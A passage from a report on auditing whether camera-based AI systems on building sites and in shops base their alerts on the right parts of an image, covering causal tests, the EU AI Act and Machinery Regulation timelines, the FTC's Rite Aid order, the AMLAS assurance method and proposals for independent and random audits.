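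The framework also includes a causal test: the auditor switches a mechanism inside the system on and off and compares the success rates. Switching off the part of the agent that processed the second word reduced its success from seven of eight commands to none, an effect of 0.875. Before this test, the auditor can break up misleading associations in the data, for example by ensuring that workers with and without vests are equally likely to wear helmets. Masking a picture is a different intervention because it removes evidence but leaves the mechanism on.

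Quigley and Maynard also require evidence that training retained the mechanism because it contributed to success. Neither of their worked examples could provide this evidence. A site manager probably does not need it, because it matters more whether the alert follows the worker's head today than why the model learned to use the head.

The framework's only two examples are the simulated agent and a set of word vectors, so it remains untested on cameras. It doesn't set pass marks, but Quigley and Maynard recommend that auditors base them on the consequences of an error and fix them before seeing the results. For the excavator, that would mean a much stricter limit on missed workers than on boxes that are slightly too wide.

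### What the EU's AI Act requires

None of the laws and standards below requires evidence of visual grounding by name. Some of their duties do leave room for it.

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It gives no percentage, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure accuracy and robustness.

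An accuracy figure alone wouldn't reveal a shortcut such as detecting vests instead of helmets. Robustness is a more promising criterion. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets it as resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. A model that fails when workers change their clothes arguably lacks that resilience, so a developer could submit an editing test as evidence of robustness.

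Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware that they may trust it too much. For systems that identify people at a distance, two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. That rule doesn't help if staff approach the wrong customer after a correct match, as may have happened at Sainsbury's.

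These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

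Whether a camera system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose, so the same model can fall under different rules:

| Use | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A shop compares customers' faces with a watchlist | High-risk, as remote biometric identification |
| A shop flags suspicious movements without identifying anyone | Probably not high-risk for that reason alone |
| An employer records each worker's helmet violations | High-risk if the system monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour |
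| A siren sounds near a bare head and the system keeps no record | Open to argument |
| Police search recorded street video for a face | High-risk, as remote biometric identification |
| Police search recorded video for fights | Depends on the purpose, for example whether the system also profiles people or assesses evidence |

A separate ban, with exceptions, covers live face recognition by police in public places. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These may settle some of the doubtful cases.

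A theft detector that doesn't identify anyone could therefore lead to a false accusation without having to meet the high-risk duties. The shop would still have to comply with other laws, such as data protection law. The AI Act also generally wouldn't apply to a system used only in a British or American shop.

The Act's technical standards are also unfinished. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish them. The standards could include dependence tests without any change to the law.

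### When the camera stops the machine

If a camera stops the excavator instead of alerting a supervisor, it performs a safety function, so EU machinery law becomes relevant. The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to AREA (2026).

As adopted in 2023, it requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This clearly covers a detector that retrains itself on site, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that was trained in the factory and doesn't change afterwards. Such a model can have exactly the same shortcuts, so whether a model keeps learning is a poor guide to how much testing it needs.

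The Omnibus also changed how this regulation relates to the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the new text, explains that most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without these AI requirements, so a buyer who wants grounding tests during that time should put them in the contract.

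### The Rite Aid order

A settlement over false accusations against customers imposes more specific duties on the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid than these EU laws do. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a judge signed on 23 February 2024, bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years and sets conditions for other automated security systems that use customers' biometric information. That term includes the characteristic movements of an identifiable person, so the conditions could also cover some pose-based theft detectors.

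Rite Aid has to test such a system before using it and at least once every 12 months afterwards, under conditions that closely match actual use. The tests must check the system's output against other evidence, such as identity documents, to measure how often the system is wrong. They must also identify what causes the errors. Rite Aid may not use a system without reliable scientific evidence that its output is likely to be accurate.

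The duty to identify causes comes closest to a grounding audit. If a theft alert continues after an auditor removes the item from the picture, the auditor may have found such a cause. But this duty might not cover a shortcut that gives the right answer throughout the test, because there would be no errors to explain.

Rite Aid also has duties that a grounding audit doesn't cover. It must have a reasonable basis for every watchlist entry, review the list at least monthly, and remove images linked to two or more wrong results. It must train staff every year, including on the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For every output, it must record whether the output was wrong and what staff did in response. In cases like those at Sainsbury's, such records could show whether the software or the staff had picked the wrong person.

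The order binds only Rite Aid, but other retailers could copy its terms. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to ask its suppliers whether they had tested their technology for accuracy. Any retailer can ask that without special expertise.

### From a safety requirement to pixels

*AMLAS* is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It comes from the University of York, where Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

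1. Define what the component must do to keep the whole system safe.
2. Turn this into requirements that engineers can measure.
3. Collect suitable data, and keep some of it separate for verification.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify that the model meets the requirements.
6. Install the component and test it within the system.

Two of its example requirements concern location. A pedestrian detector's box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person, and the detector must locate a specified feature to within 5 pixels.

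These examples need adapting for a building site. The limit on box size doesn't exclude a box that is too small, which could cut off a worker's feet and so distort the measured distance.

The pixel limit also allows a larger error at long range. For the 6-metre-high camera in the earlier example, five pixels equal about 3 metres at a distance of 60 metres. To keep the error there below 1 metre, the limit would have to be about 1.7 pixels. The site should therefore first decide how many metres of error it can accept, then calculate the pixel limit from that.

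Neither example requires dependence. Hawkins and colleagues accept interpretability as a safety requirement only if it has a clear link to safety outcomes. Dependence could pass that test for the helmet monitor, because a model that relies on vests would miss bare heads. The requirement could be that the alert stops in at least 95% of test images after an editor adds a helmet, and in no more than 2% after an equally large edit elsewhere.

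Following AMLAS takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. AMLAS also focuses on models that developers train in advance on labelled examples. A site that buys access to a general-purpose VLM usually can't document how the supplier trained it, so the site would have to rely more on its own tests of the finished system.

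Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup without machine learning may reduce the assurance that the learned component needs. A distance sensor that stops the excavator independently could protect the worker in this way, provided that dust or rain doesn't disable the sensor and the camera together.

General functional safety standards cover control systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, but they offer less specific help. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses the use of AI in such systems. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no binding requirements.

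### Who should do the audit?

No single party usually has everything an audit needs:

| Test | Access needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The system's answers and boxes for marked site images | Buyer, if the system exports boxes |
| Masking and editing | A way to submit altered images | Developer, or a buyer whose contract allows it |
| Changes in confidence | The probabilities behind each answer | Developer |
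| Attention, probes and switching off mechanisms | The model's weights and internal signals | Developer, or anyone if the model is open |
| Why training retained a mechanism | Training records and earlier versions of the model | Developer |
| Human response | The site, its staff and the alert log | Buyer |
| Watchlists and lawful use | Records of entries and of how staff used the system | Buyer or a regulator |

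Some camera systems accept only live video. An auditor can test these by changing the scene instead of the image, for example by having a volunteer take off a helmet in front of the camera while the excavator is switched off.

Developers can test a model most thoroughly, but they also profit from a good result. The AI Act relies heavily on developers, who assess their own compliance for most stand-alone high-risk systems. Buyers have relevant footage and suffer some of the harm when a system fails, but few shops or building firms employ anyone who can run a masking test. A buyer who has already paid for the system may also not want to publish a bad result.

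An independent auditor is therefore the best choice for any system that can lead to an accusation or stop a machine. The auditor also needs access, because an outsider without it can do little more than repeat the supplier's demonstration. The buyer should secure that access in the contract. Similarly, Rite Aid's contracts must require suppliers to provide all the information needed for its yearly risk assessment. The auditor should also choose the cameras and keep the test images secret.

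Random inspection is another possibility for public cameras. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan. The operator would have to declare the cameras, time range and purpose before any AI output leaves a city's system. An independent Recorder would check the declaration against the rules and store its decision in a ledger that is hard to alter. The Recorder couldn't see the footage, so an operator could claim to be looking for a missing child and then use the output for something else. Unannounced audits are meant to catch this by comparing the declaration with what the operator released.

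Fujii argues that the expected penalty should exceed the expected benefit of misuse. If audits catch one misuse in 50, for example, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the benefit. Such a penalty may deter an operator who lies about a search, but it won't stop a model from marking the wrong person by mistake.

Fujii's audits don't test visual grounding, but inspectors could add such a test. If 2% of a city's alerts mark the wrong person, a random sample of 100 alerts has an 87% chance of including at least one such alert (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The inspectors would also have to sample footage without alerts to find missed events.

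The proposal has other limits. An operator who bypasses the system leaves no record in the ledger, and the operators could gain influence over the Recorder that is supposed to check them. If a city adopts discriminatory rules, the Recorder may enforce them as written.

### Can an audit create undeserved trust?

A supplier that passes an audit will probably advertise it, and a buyer may take "independently audited for visual grounding" to mean that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues discuss this danger as "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. They also cite a critic who argues that AI developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases.

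The objection is convincing when an audit ends in a single pass or fail. The helmet monitor with a net dependence of 0.45 could pass a test that checks only whether its answers depend on the head at all, even though it often reported a missing helmet when the head was hidden. A short list of the failures would inform the buyer better than a certificate that omitted this.

Refusing to audit still leaves a risk of undeserved trust, because the buyer then has to rely on the supplier's accuracy figure, which gives even less evidence of how the system reaches its answers.

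Feakins and colleagues propose building the safety case throughout a system's life, from the first design decisions until it is switched off. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and that testing is only one step. On the building site, this means asking, before anyone buys a camera system, whether a barrier or a distance sensor would work better. It also means deciding in advance which audit result would stop the purchase, because the audit can't make the site safer if the manager would install the system whatever the result.

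The report should state the test conditions next to the result and say that the result is no longer valid when those conditions change. For the excavator alert, it could say that the result covers four named cameras in daylight and one version of the model, and that it lapses if anyone moves a camera or installs an update. The supervisor should get the same information in a form that helps during a shift, such as "this system often misses workers more than 40 metres from the camera".
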